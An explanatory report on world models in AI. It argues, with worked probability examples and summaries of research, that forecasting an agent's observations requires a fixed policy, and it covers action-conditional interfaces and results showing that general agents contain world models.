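# Why a world model needs a fixed policy to predict the future, and what happens when an agent models itself

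## What would it mean for an agent to have a perfect model of its world?

In artificial intelligence and the theory of rational choice, a world model is whatever an agent, or its designer, uses to predict what the agent will observe. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry a working model of their surroundings, on which they can try out an action before taking it. Engineers now build world models for robots, game-playing programs and video generators, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some of the disagreement is about engineering, such as whether a model should predict every pixel or only a compressed summary of the scene. There is also disagreement about what a model must get right to count as perfect, which would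 remain even if every model were flawless.

### Forecasting from a window

Suppose a person forecasts the weather from her window. Each morning she notes the sky, the wind and the barometer reading, and estimates the probability of rain. This is passive prediction, because nothing she does affects the weather. A perfect model is easy to define in this case. It is the true probability distribution over her next observation given everything she has observed so far, written P(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ), where each o is one morning's observation.

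An agent with a perfect model can still be wrong about what happens tomorrow, even though it has nothing left to learn about how to forecast it. If the true chance of rain after a particular run of mornings is 30 per cent, the perfect model gives 30 per cent. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shaking the foundations* that predicting this way is optimal on average under the logarithmic loss, a scoring rule that penalises a forecaster more the less probability she gave to what then happened. When the true chance is 30 per cent, a forecast of 30 per cent has an average loss of about 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50 per cent and 0.76 for an overconfident 10 per cent.

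### A forecaster that acts

Now a household robot takes her place. It has a camera, wheels and an arm, and it shares a flat with two people and a dog. What the camera shows next depends on both the flat and where the robot drives. Prediction has become interactive, because the robot helps to produce the observations it forecasts.

The usual vocabulary for this situation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents it in a very general form. The robot is the agent, and everything outside it, including the people and the dog, is the environment. At each step the robot takes an action, such as opening a door or waiting, and receives an observation, such as a camera frame. If a designer also sends it a numerical reward for good work, that number counts here as part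 of the observation. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ.

Two rules then describe everything that happens. The environment, μ(o | h, a), gives the probability of each next observation o after history h and action a. The policy, π(a | h), gives the probability of each action a after history h. A robot that always does the same thing after the same history also has a policy, in which every probability is zero or one.

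Both rules take in the whole history because the latest camera frame leaves a lot out. If the dog was asleep behind the sofa a minute ago, it is probably still there, even though the camera now shows an empty hall. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the past can matter even when the agent sees the current situation completely, because earlier steps help reveal what kind of environment it is in.

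Defining a policy over whole histories has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose the robot runs a learning algorithm, bumps into the kitchen door twice, and from then on goes round by the hall. Its behaviour has changed, but its policy has not: the same rule that sent it to the kitchen after a history with no bumps sends it to the hall after a history with two. A learning algorithm that nobody alters is one fixed policy. The policy changes only when something replaces the rule, as when an engineer installs new software. (Practitioners often use the word more narrowly, for whatever a neural network does between one training update and the next, and on that usage a learning robot changes its policy all the time.)

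### Two kinds of perfection

The robot is in the hall, facing the closed kitchen door. There is a 20 per cent chance that the dog is lying behind it. If the robot opens the door, its camera will show a dog with probability 0.2 and an empty kitchen with probability 0.8. If the robot turns round and drives onto its charging dock, the camera will show the dock's green light.

An action-conditional model takes actions as inputs and predicts the observations that would follow them. A perfect one is μ, the environment's own rule. Its predictions are correct for every action after every history, including histories that will never occur. But it doesn't include the probability that the robot will open the door, so on its own it can't predict what the camera will show a moment from now.

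A policy-relative model does answer that question, because it forecasts the observations that occur under one given policy. If the robot always docks at this hour, the perfect forecast is a green light with probability one, and the dog behind the door does not affect it. If a more inquisitive robot were in the same hall, with the same dog behind the same door, the perfect forecast would be different, even though nothing about the flat had changed.

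So each model can be flawless and still lack information the other has. More data or a bigger computer would not help, since neither model contains an error to correct. The rest of this report depends on the difference between knowing what each action would lead to and knowing what will happen.

The literature does not always distinguish models that take actions as an input from models that don't. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists dependence on actions among the properties that separate a world model from other predictors, and gives the example of asking what would happen after a left turn instead of a right. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, covers both kinds by defining a world model as something that predicts from a history and, "optionally", a candidate sequence of actions. Zhu separately defines models that predict the next observation without taking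 the current action as an input. Such models can learn from ordinary video, which is plentiful and carries no record of anyone's actions, but Zhu notes that they implicitly average over whatever behaviour the data contain. A model that learns from videos of people in kitchens will predict that a fridge door is about to open when a hand moves towards it, which is a poor prediction for a robot that is reaching out to wipe the handle.

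Forecasting the robot's actions along with its observations does not fully close the gap. *World-action models*, which predict both, can make such a joint forecast. Dividing the joint probability of an action and an observation by the probability of the action gives the probability of the observation given the action. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that an exact joint forecast yields these conditional probabilities, but only for actions that have some chance of occurring. For the robot that always docks, the calculation at the kitchen door is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The paper treats it as a separate question whether the conditional probabilities, where they exist, describe the effect of the action.

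### Conditioning and intervening

The forecaster's barometer shows why that question is separate. A drop in atmospheric pressure makes the barometer fall and tends to bring a storm soon afterwards, but the barometer's fall does not cause the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes this example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

Suppose pressure is low on one day in five. On a low-pressure day, the barometer reads low with probability 0.9, and a storm comes with probability 0.9. On any other day, each has probability 0.1. The barometer therefore reads low on 26 per cent of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and by the same calculation storms come on 26 per cent of days.

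The forecaster sees that the barometer reads low. Out of every 26 low readings, 18 fall on days when the pressure really is low, so she raises her probability of a storm to about 0.65. She has conditioned on the reading, which means she has treated it as evidence about whatever produced it. Now suppose the barometer reads low because she has just pushed the needle down with her finger. The needle's position is no longer evidence about the air, so her probability of a storm should stay at 0.26. She has intervened, which means she has set the reading from outside and cut it off from its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first probability as P(storm | low) and the second as P(storm | do(low)). Hausman (2010), in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, says that conditioning takes the probability distribution as given, while intervening changes it.

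These figures come from *Causal Models* (2018), another entry in the same encyclopedia. Its example is a woman with an occasional potassium deficiency that causes her both to eat bananas and to get migraines. In this case, the variable she sets is her own action. If she treats eating a banana as evidence, it indicates a higher risk of migraine, so she should not eat one. If she treats it as an intervention, the risk is 0.26 either way, so she may as well enjoy the banana. Evidential and causal decision theorists give her opposite advice, and Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the long dispute between them comes from this distinction.

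The robot's two kinds of model treat actions differently. In the rule μ(o | h, a), the action is an intervention. Ortega and colleagues explain that control theorists leave the agent out of the probabilistic model, so an action is an index that picks one distribution out of a family, rather than an uncertain event with causes of its own. A model that forecasts actions alongside observations does treat them as events with causes. If such a model learned from recordings of the two owners, it would learn from people who mostly open the kitchen door when they hear the dog whining behind it. In the recordings, an opened door usually reveals a dog, but a robot that can't hear the whining and opens the door on a whim will find one a fifth of the time.

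### Outside the world or inside it

Treating actions as set from outside the world is natural when the agent really is outside it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game.

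The best-known theory of such an agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent. It starts with some degree of belief in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. It revises these beliefs as it makes observations, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No machine can run AIXI, because it is uncomputable.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with a second character, Emmy, who is an embedded agent, meaning that she lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings and is smaller than they are, and her choice of action is one more fact about the world she is reasoning about. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both authors worked, explains the problem this creates for a perfect model. To model the world in every detail,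 Emmy would have to model herself in every detail, and that self-model alone would be as big as she is.

Like Emmy, the robot is part of its world, even if it is convenient to treat the two as separate. Its processor warms the hall cupboard, and its owners talk about it over dinner. Meulemans and colleagues use the word "universe" for the agent and its environment together. A complete description of the robot's universe would include the robot's policy, so it would contain the forecast that the action-conditional model lacked. But it would no longer leave the robot's action as an open input. If the description already settles that the robot will dock, it is no longer obvious what the question "What would I see if I opened the door?" means.

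### When the simple picture fails

If the robot stays outside the flat and never changes its policy, and the flat responds only to what the robot does, prediction is about as straightforward as it was at the window. This is because a policy and an environment together determine a single probability distribution over histories. Real agents depart from these conditions in several ways.

Agents' policies change. For example, an engineer might update a robot's software, and the robot starts opening doors that it used to pass. A forecast made before the update assumed the robot would keep passing those doors, and the records from that time contain little or nothing about what lies behind them.

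An agent also has to predict itself. Whether the robot should now drive to the far bedroom depends on whether it will come back to charge at three o'clock, and the robot decides that too. To plan, it must assume something about its later choices, and that assumption can affect what it then chooses.

The world can also react to the policy itself, before any action has revealed it. Suppose the owners read the robot's software before they go out, and lock the balcony door if they find any circumstances in which the robot would go through it. Two robots that have behaved identically up to that moment may then see different things, one an open door and the other a locked one, because of what each would have done. The rule μ(o | h, a) can't represent this, since the observation now depends on π as well. Forecasts can have a similar problem. In MIRI's example, a mapmaker is mapping a road still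 under construction, and the builders will see the map and are determined to prove it wrong. They will avoid any definite route the mapmaker draws.

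## Why can observations not be predicted until the policy is fixed?

The probability of a history is a product of terms from the policy and terms from the environment. For a robot that acts and observes twice, there are four terms, and each one depends on everything that has already happened:

P(a₁o₁a₂o₂) = π(a₁) × μ(o₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁o₁) × μ(o₂ | a₁o₁, a₂)

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the probability of a history of t steps as the product of t terms from the policy and t from the environment. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) groups these terms into two factors, so the probability of a history h is Pπ(h) × Pμ(h). Pμ(h) is the probability that the environment would produce the observations in h if the agent took the actions in h, and Pπ(h) is the probability that the agent would take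 those actions if the environment produced those observations. Calculating the probability that h happens requires both factors.

To forecast observations without the actions, sum the product over everything the robot might do. For the next observation after a history h, the sum is:

P(o | h) = Σₐ π(a | h) × μ(o | h, a)

This is an average of the environment's probabilities, weighted by the policy. The forecast depends on how likely the agent is to take each action, unless every action leads to the same probability of o. The weather forecaster at her window could ignore her own behaviour because nothing she did changed the weather.

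### Two doors

An agent faces two doors, each with a light above it. At every step it looks at one door and sees a red or green light. The left door's light is red with probability 0.9 and the right door's with probability 0.2, independently at each step. The agent looks at the left door first. What is the probability that the second light it sees is red?

The probability that the second observation is red depends on the agent's policy, which has not been fixed yet. Suppose the agent stays at the same door after red and switches doors after green (stay-on-red). With probability 0.9 it sees red first, stays at the left door, and has a 0.9 chance of seeing red again. With probability 0.1 it sees green first, switches to the right door, and has a 0.2 chance of seeing red. The probability that the second observation is red is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. If the agent instead switches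 after red and stays after green (leave-on-red), the probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. The doors and the first action are the same in both cases.

| First light, then second | Stay-on-red | Leave-on-red |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Red, green | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Green, red | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Green, green | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Any sequence with a red second light | 0.83 | 0.27 |

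The difference persists in the long run. An agent following stay-on-red looks at the left door eight times in nine and sees red about 82 per cent of the time. An agent following leave-on-red looks at the left door two times in eleven and sees red about 33 per cent of the time.

Someone who recorded only the colours might well conclude that the two agents lived in different worlds. Under stay-on-red, the second light is red with probability 0.9 if the first was red and 0.2 if it was green. Under leave-on-red, those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9. Like the models trained on kitchen videos, a model that learns from the colours alone also learns the agent's habits. *World-models containing self-models* proposes to use this effect with a model that maps each state of the world directly to the next, without taking an action as input, and so implicitly models how the system chooses its actions.

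*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) writes the policy as a superscript on every observation, so the second observation, for example, is defined only under a particular policy.

### One distribution for each pair

The policy's rule and the environment's rule together determine the probability of every finite history. After any history, the policy's probabilities add up to one over the actions, and for each action the environment's probabilities add up to one over the observations. So the probabilities of all histories of a given length also add up to one, as the first four entries in each column of the table do. A standard theorem from 1949 shows that exactly one distribution over infinite histories agrees with these step-by-step rules. Anyone who has both rules can work out every conditional probability between actions and observations, as *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and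 underlying deterministic environments* (2018) points out.

The environment alone gives no such distribution. For a single look, it assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at the left door and 0.2 and 0.8 at the right. These add up to two because they belong to two separate distributions, one for each action. Leike objects to an older technical name for environments containing the word "conditional", because an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and observations.

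Even in a deterministic environment, observations cannot be predicted until the policy is fixed. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent and an environment as two idealised computers joined by tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes observations on another for the agent to read. If both machines are deterministic, each pair of them produces exactly one sequence of actions and observations. Without the agent, the environment still has a definite response to every possible input, but it has no input to respond to.

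Rewards also can't be predicted until the policy is fixed, because they are part of what the agent observes. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) defines an environment by the probabilities of observations and rewards given the agent's actions. Its definition of expected future reward therefore also needs a policy to supply those actions. If each red light is worth one point, the agent earns an average of 1.73 points over its first two looks under stay-on-red and 1.17 under leave-on-red.

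Computer scientists reached the same rule while working on program verification. Some programs use randomness and also contain choices that the program leaves open. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024) explain in *J-P* that the possible runs of such a program have no unique probabilities until a scheduler resolves those choices. A scheduler is a function that picks the next action based on the states visited so far, so it is a policy.

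An event's probability can still be bounded without a policy. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) takes the lowest and highest probability that an event can have over all schedulers, which correspond to choices made by an opponent and by an ally. For a red second light, these are 0.2 (always switch) and 0.9 (always stay), a range too wide to be much use as a forecast. For other events the range can be narrow. The probability of at least one red light in the first two looks lies between 0.92 and 0.99 whatever the agent does, because the first light is so likely to be red. Such a range may be enough for an engineer who only needs a guarantee.

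### Perfect relative to a policy

A policy-relative model is perfect exactly when its probability for each next observation equals the weighted average Σₐ π(a | h) × μ(o | h, a) after every history h that can occur when the policy runs in the true environment. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) call these histories realisable in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, meaning that the product of their policy terms and environment terms is greater than zero. A perfect model can make any predictions after other histories.

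Suppose the agent always looks left. Two worlds differ only in the right door, which shows red with probability 0.2 in one and 0.99 in the other. Every possible history contains only looks to the left, so the right door's probability never enters the product, and both worlds give each history the same probability. A Bayesian who starts with even odds between the worlds will still have even odds after a million looks, but she will assign the correct probabilities to this agent's observations throughout.

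If the agent looked right once, a red light would multiply the odds in favour of the 0.99 world by about five, and a green light would multiply the odds in favour of the 0.2 world by 80. If it looked right on even one step in a hundred, chosen at random, the data would eventually distinguish the two worlds. An agent that always looks left never produces this evidence, however much data it produces.

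Theorems about learning have the same limit. Meulemans and colleagues give a version of a classic convergence result in which a Bayesian learner's forecasts under a policy converge to the true ones under that same policy, provided its beliefs give positive weight to the true environment. Leike concludes that an agent that wants reward therefore learns the value of the actions it takes, but not of those it doesn't take. If the agent at the left door wants red lights and believes that the right door rarely shows them, it has no reason to look. In the 0.99 world, it will keep choosing the left door even though the right one is better, and none of its forecasts will turn out wrong.

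A perfect policy-relative model also leaves part of the policy undetermined. Suppose a second agent always looks left too, but would switch to the right if it ever saw a blue light. No light is ever blue, so the two agents produce the same histories with the same probabilities. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) proves a related result, that two deterministic policies give the same probability to any history they both allow. Two reds in a row at the left door have probability 0.81 under both "always left" and stay-on-red. A deterministic policy sets only which histories are possible, and the environment sets their probabilities. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) similarly describes choosing a policy as choosing a subset of the environment's dynamics.

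### What counts as fixed

A fixed policy can still produce varied behaviour. It can be random and still give a definite forecast. An agent that picks its second door by flipping a fair coin sees red there with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. A fixed policy can also react to observations, as stay-on-red does, or depend on the time. For example, if an agent looks left on odd steps and right on even ones, its second light is red with probability 0.2. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a policy "stationary" only if it stays the same at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) defines a policy as a whole sequence of decision rules, so a single policy can use different rules at different steps.

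A fixed policy can include learning. Suppose an agent looks once at each door, left first. From then on, it looks right if only the right door showed red, and left otherwise. The probability that it sees green at the left and red at the right, and so settles on the right door, is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The third light it sees is therefore red with probability 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.886. Anyone who knows each door's probabilities and the learning rule can calculate this before the agent has learned anything.

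Abel and colleagues treat an agent and a policy as the same thing. They describe a learner as switching among simpler base policies, with a learning rule that picks one after each history. In a neural network, each setting of the weights is a base policy, and the training method picks the next setting. They prove that any agent in any environment can be described this way, using any of infinitely many sets of base policies that leave out the agent itself. For example, if the base policies are "always left" and "always right", stay-on-red changes policy after every green light, but if we count the whole rule as one policy, it never changes. Whether a policy "changes" therefore depends partly on how we describe the agent, and the probabilities of the lights are the same under either description.

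Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded reinforcement learning algorithms as they learned many different tasks. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each action from the long record before it. Then they froze the network's weights and gave it new tasks. In one, an agent must find an invisible goal in a nine-by-nine room, knowing only its own position and the rewards it has received. The network improved with practice despite its fixed weights, because its input included a growing record of earlier attempts. Laskin and colleagues call a policy that takes in this much history an algorithm.

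"The policy has changed" can mean that a single rule has reached a new stage. A forecast that takes the whole rule into account already allows for this, but a model fitted only to an early stage does not. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), the share of observations that a frozen world model predicted exactly fell from 81 to 68 per cent as the agent trained, while a model that kept learning stayed at 84 to 86 per cent.

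Someone outside the agent can also replace its policy, as the engineer does when updating the household robot. The old policy doesn't determine what the robot does after the update. We could count the engineer as part of the agent, so that a single policy covers the periods before and after the update. But then a forecast needs the probabilities of the engineer's actions, which may be harder to get than the robot's source code.

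Alexander and colleagues give a case that falls in between. A program checks the computer's clock when it starts, then behaves as one agent if it is morning and another if it is afternoon. If the history doesn't record the time, no function from histories to actions matches what the program does. A forecaster has to average over the two policies unless they can see a clock and so know which one to use.

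### Averaging over policies

If a forecaster can average over two policies, perhaps she can average over all of them and never fix one, as Bayesians already do with environments they are unsure about. For example, if she gives equal probability to stay-on-red and leave-on-red, her probability of a red second light is 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.55.

This does show that a forecaster need not know the policy. But her average is itself a forecast for one particular policy. Alexander and colleagues consider an agent that draws one policy from a list by lottery before it starts, and keeps to it from then on. They prove that a single policy, with no lottery at the start, gives every history the same probability. If the lottery picks policy πᵢ with probability wᵢ, this single policy takes action a after history h with probability

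Σᵢ wᵢ Pπᵢ(ha) / Σᵢ wᵢ Pπᵢ(h)

where ha is the history h followed by the action a. This is the probability that a Bayesian observer would give to the action if she knew the list and the odds of the lottery, and had watched the agent so far. (After histories that no policy on the list could produce, the formula is undefined, and Alexander and colleagues simply make all actions equally likely.) With equal weights on stay-on-red and leave-on-red, the single policy stays at the left door with probability 0.5 after its first light. If that light was red and it stayed, it follows stay-on-red for ever after, because leave-on-red would have switched.

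Averaging over the two policies differs from assuming that the agent chooses a door at random at every step, although both give 0.55 for the second light. Suppose the agent sees red, stays, and sees red again. The forecaster who averaged over the policies now knows that the agent is following stay-on-red, so she forecasts a red third light with probability 0.9. If she had assumed random choices, she would still forecast 0.55. She already knew the doors' probabilities, so her forecast improved because she learned about the agent. She could do this only because her prior over policies was a model of the agent.

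Her first forecast also depends on the weights she chose. If she gives stay-on-red a weight of 0.9, the probability of a red second light is about 0.77, and if she gives it 0.1, the probability is about 0.33. Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the actions are counted. Equal weights on the two doors give 0.55. But if the agent can look at the left door either standing or crouching, and at the right door only standing, equal weights on the three actions give 0.67. If she refuses to choose any weights, she can only say that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.9.

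She may also be unsure about the doors. If her initial beliefs about the agent and the doors are independent, the split into Pπ(h) and Pμ(h) keeps them independent. The agent's actions change only her beliefs about the agent, and the lights change only her beliefs about the doors. But her joint prior may connect the two. For example, she may think agents tend to stay at the left where the right door seldom shows red. Then each time the agent stays at the left, she gets a little more evidence about the right door, even though the agent has never looked at it.

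## Does a model that takes actions as inputs remove the need for a policy?

A designer could reply that a world model doesn't need a policy if it takes actions as inputs. For each sequence of actions, the model gives the probabilities of the observations that would follow, and these are the same whoever takes the actions. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) develops this idea for engineers who want to test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it. The engineers don't yet know how the agent behaves, so they need a world model that doesn't assume a policy.

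The title comes from a thought experiment in which a computer reads the output signals of a brain in a vat and sends back plausible sensations, so the brain may not be able to tell where it is. Rosas and colleagues conclude that an ideal simulation depends only on the actions the agent can take, the outcomes that can reach it, and the statistical relationship between them, so an engineer testing a simple robot doesn't have to simulate the quantum physics of the whole planet.

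### The interface

Rosas and colleagues call this relationship an interface. Formally, it is a collection of probability distributions over sequences of outcomes, one for each sequence of actions. An interface is *anticipation-free* if the first t outcomes depend only on the first t actions:

p(o₁…oₜ | a₁a₂a₃…) = p(o₁…oₜ | a₁…aₜ)

The robot's actions tomorrow can't change what it sees today. The right-hand side is then the product of the environment's terms, which is the factor Pμ(h) in the probability of a history.

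Their example is a robot with a deck of cards. At each step, the robot either moves the top card to the bottom or shuffles the deck, then looks at the new top card. Its camera can only distinguish red from black. Suppose the deck has two red cards and two black ones. If the robot shuffles twice, it sees two reds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If it shuffles once and then moves the top card, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, because only one of the three remaining cards is red. The interface includes both probabilities but doesn't specify how often the robot shuffles.

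The interface also covers robots that react to what they see. Over five steps there are 32 sequences of actions, and so 32 distributions. A robot that chooses each action based on the colours it has seen so far has 2³¹ possible deterministic plans, more than two billion, but the 32 distributions are enough for all of them. The probability that a plan produces a particular run of colours is the probability of that run in the distribution for the actions the plan would take on seeing those colours.

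### Many machines for one interface

Storing an interface as a list is infeasible for long sequences, so Rosas and colleagues generate it with a *transducer*, a machine with a memory. At each step, given an action a and its current memory state s, the machine produces an outcome o and a new memory state s′ with probability κ(o, s′ | a, s).

Many transducers can generate the same interface. One machine for the small deck stores the exact order of the four cards, which takes 24 states. Since the robot can't tell cards of the same color apart, an engineer can merge the orders that look the same to it, leaving six states. A machine that stores the whole history can generate any interface, but its memory grows without limit. The two doors in the earlier example need no memory, because each light is independent of what came before.

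The six-state machine is small, but the robot couldn't track its state, because the order of the deck includes cards the robot hasn't seen. Rosas and colleagues call a model *predictive* if its memory holds no information about future outcomes beyond what the history already provides. The smallest predictive model puts two histories in the same class if they give the same probabilities to every future run of outcomes under every future sequence of actions, and it remembers only which class the current history belongs to. They call this model the ε-transducer, and prove that merging states that behave alike reduces every predictive model of an interface to it. After merging, two designers who started from quite different theories of what lies behind the colours would have the same machine, apart from the names of its states.

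If a model is not predictive, merging its states can produce different minimal machines depending on the starting point, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that builds the smallest one. Allowing negative "probabilities" can shrink some machines further, but you can't run the resulting machines by drawing their states at random.

In their version of the card example, they count 13! possible arrangements, about six billion, and argue that a predictive model needs only the numbers of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, or roughly 13² = 169 states. Those counts are enough only until the cards come round again. Suppose the robot with four cards has seen red then black since the last shuffle, and another robot has seen black then red. Their counts are the same, and the next card is equally likely to be red or black for both. But if each robot moves the top card to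 the bottom three times, the first card it saw returns to the top, and that card is red for one robot and black for the other. The exact minimal model therefore has to track the order of the colours as well. For the four-card deck, it has ten states once the robot has seen a card. In four of them part of the colour order is still unknown, and in the other six the robot knows all of it.

None of these ten states describes how the robot behaves, so the best possible predictor of this world, given what the robot can see, doesn't contain a policy.

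### Earlier forms of the idea

Michael Littman and Richard Sutton proposed predictive state representations in 2001. These describe the current situation entirely by predictions of this kind, such as the probability of seeing two reds if the robot moved the top card twice. Rosas and colleagues equate the grouping of histories behind the ε-transducer with this approach.

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, treats actions as inputs too. Each environment it considers is a program that reads actions and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI adds up the weights of the programs that would have output what it has seen. It supplies the missing policy by assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step.

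With general value functions, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2011, the questioner specifies a policy, a signal to add up and a rule for when to stop. For example, suppose a robot starts with a shuffled deck of two red and two black cards, and the question is how many red cards it will see before the first black one. If its policy is to keep moving the top card off the deck, the average is 2/3. If it instead puts each card back and reshuffles, the average is 1.

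### From "if" to "will"

An interface gives the right probability for anything that would follow if the robot took certain actions, or followed a certain plan. It gives no forecast until somebody supplies the plan. Suppose the robot shuffles the small deck and looks at the top card. The chance that the next card it sees is red depends on how the robot reacts to the first:

| What the robot does after the first card | Probability that the second card is red |
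|---|---|
| Always shuffles | 1/2 |
| Always moves the top card | 1/2 |
| Shuffles after red, moves after black | 7/12 |
| Moves after red, shuffles after black | 5/12 |

Both fixed sequences of actions give red a probability of exactly one half, but the two robots that react to the first card see red more or less often than that. A forecaster needs to know how the robot's shuffling depends on the first card, because she can't work out the probability from how often it shuffles alone.

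The engineers testing an agent in a simulated world don't have this problem, because the agent supplies the policy. They feed its actions into the transducer one at a time and watch what happens. To predict how often the agent would see red, they would also need a model of the agent.

### What the interface takes for granted

A model without a policy can be correct only if the world reacts to the agent's actions and nothing else about the agent. This condition fails when the owners lock the balcony door after reading the robot's software.

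The actions also have to be free inputs. The model must accept any action after any history, and the choice of action must carry no extra information about what is hidden. This requires care when estimating an interface from records. Suppose a robot shuffles after a red card and moves the top card after a black one. In its records, the first card is red in every run where the second action was a shuffle. An analyst who sorted the runs by their full action sequences would conclude that the first card is certain to be red if the robot shuffles afterwards, but in the interface the probability is one half whatever the robot does next.

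Finally, the agent's inner workings must affect the world only through its actions. Suppose the robot's processor and lamp share a battery. Two robots take the same actions, but one computes for longer before each, so its lamp goes out sooner and it can no longer see the cards. An engineer could repair the model by counting the processor's power use as another action. But the list of actions would then include things the robot never chose to do, and for an agent made of the same stuff as its surroundings, the list could become very long.

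### Recovering the world from a policy

So far we have treated the environment and the policy as separate. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at enough different goals, its policy contains an approximate model of its environment.

Their theorem assumes a simple world with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. The agent has at least two actions and does not randomise. Its policy takes a goal as an input along with the history, so it is a family of policies, one for each goal. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the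 number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.3 when a robot pushes it. An experimenter doesn't know this number and can only watch what the robot chooses. She asks it to press one of two buttons and then push the door ten times, returning to the door after each attempt. If the robot presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. Its choice of button therefore shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

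When k is 2, the right button wins with probability 0.62, so a perfect agent presses it. When k is 3, the left button wins with probability 0.65, so the agent switches to the left. The experimenter divides 3 by the ten attempts and gets 0.3. A less competent agent, with δ = 0.5, might switch when k is 2, 3 or 4, so her estimate could be from 0.2 to 0.4. She can reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's choices by repeating this for every state, action and next state.

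Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, since each push adds two sub-goals and the button adds one. With δ = 0.5, the bound for the sticky door is about 0.20. With a hundred pushes it falls to 0.065. Even an agent that fails often must therefore have an accurate model, provided its failure rate stays the same on long enough goals. But it can still be ignorant of rare events. If the door opened only once in a hundred pushes, the bound at a hundred pushes would be 0.014. This is larger than the probability itself, 0.01, so the agent might choose as if it believed the door never opened.

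Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps long. For the agents with the most training, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200 or more. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. These agents planned with an explicit model they had learned, although the method used only their choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the extraction works, but it doesn't test whether agents trained without a model develop one.

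It is harder to infer what an agent knows from its choices if it randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, but only for failure rates below one half. The limit is needed because a robot can meet the standard for δ = 0.5 on the door bets without knowing anything about the door. If it chooses its button by flipping a coin, it wins half the time whatever the door's probability is, and that is always at least half of the best achievable chance. Cifuentes also extends the result to worlds that the agent sees only in part, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

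Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve with its very next action, and prove that its policy can't be used to narrow down any of the environment's probabilities. For example, if every action had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whether the door opened always, never or three times in ten. An agent with such goals only has to know which action is best, not how likely it is to succeed.

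The theorem proves that an agent's policy contains enough information to construct a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The experimenter recovers an action-conditional model, so, like the designer with her interface, she can't use it alone to forecast what the robot will see this afternoon. She must also know which goal the robot has been given. Richens and colleagues point out that planning uses an environment and a goal to find a policy, and that inverse reinforcement learning uses an environment and a policy to infer a goal. Their method uses a policy and its goals to find the environment.

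### How much one goal requires

A robot that can do almost anything on request is an extreme case. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an optimal policy for a single goal reveals about the world. The world has n states and m actions, and the agent sees the current state and always takes the same action in a given state. Its goal is to collect reward, which depends on the state it is in. An observer who starts out treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world by learning which policy is optimal.

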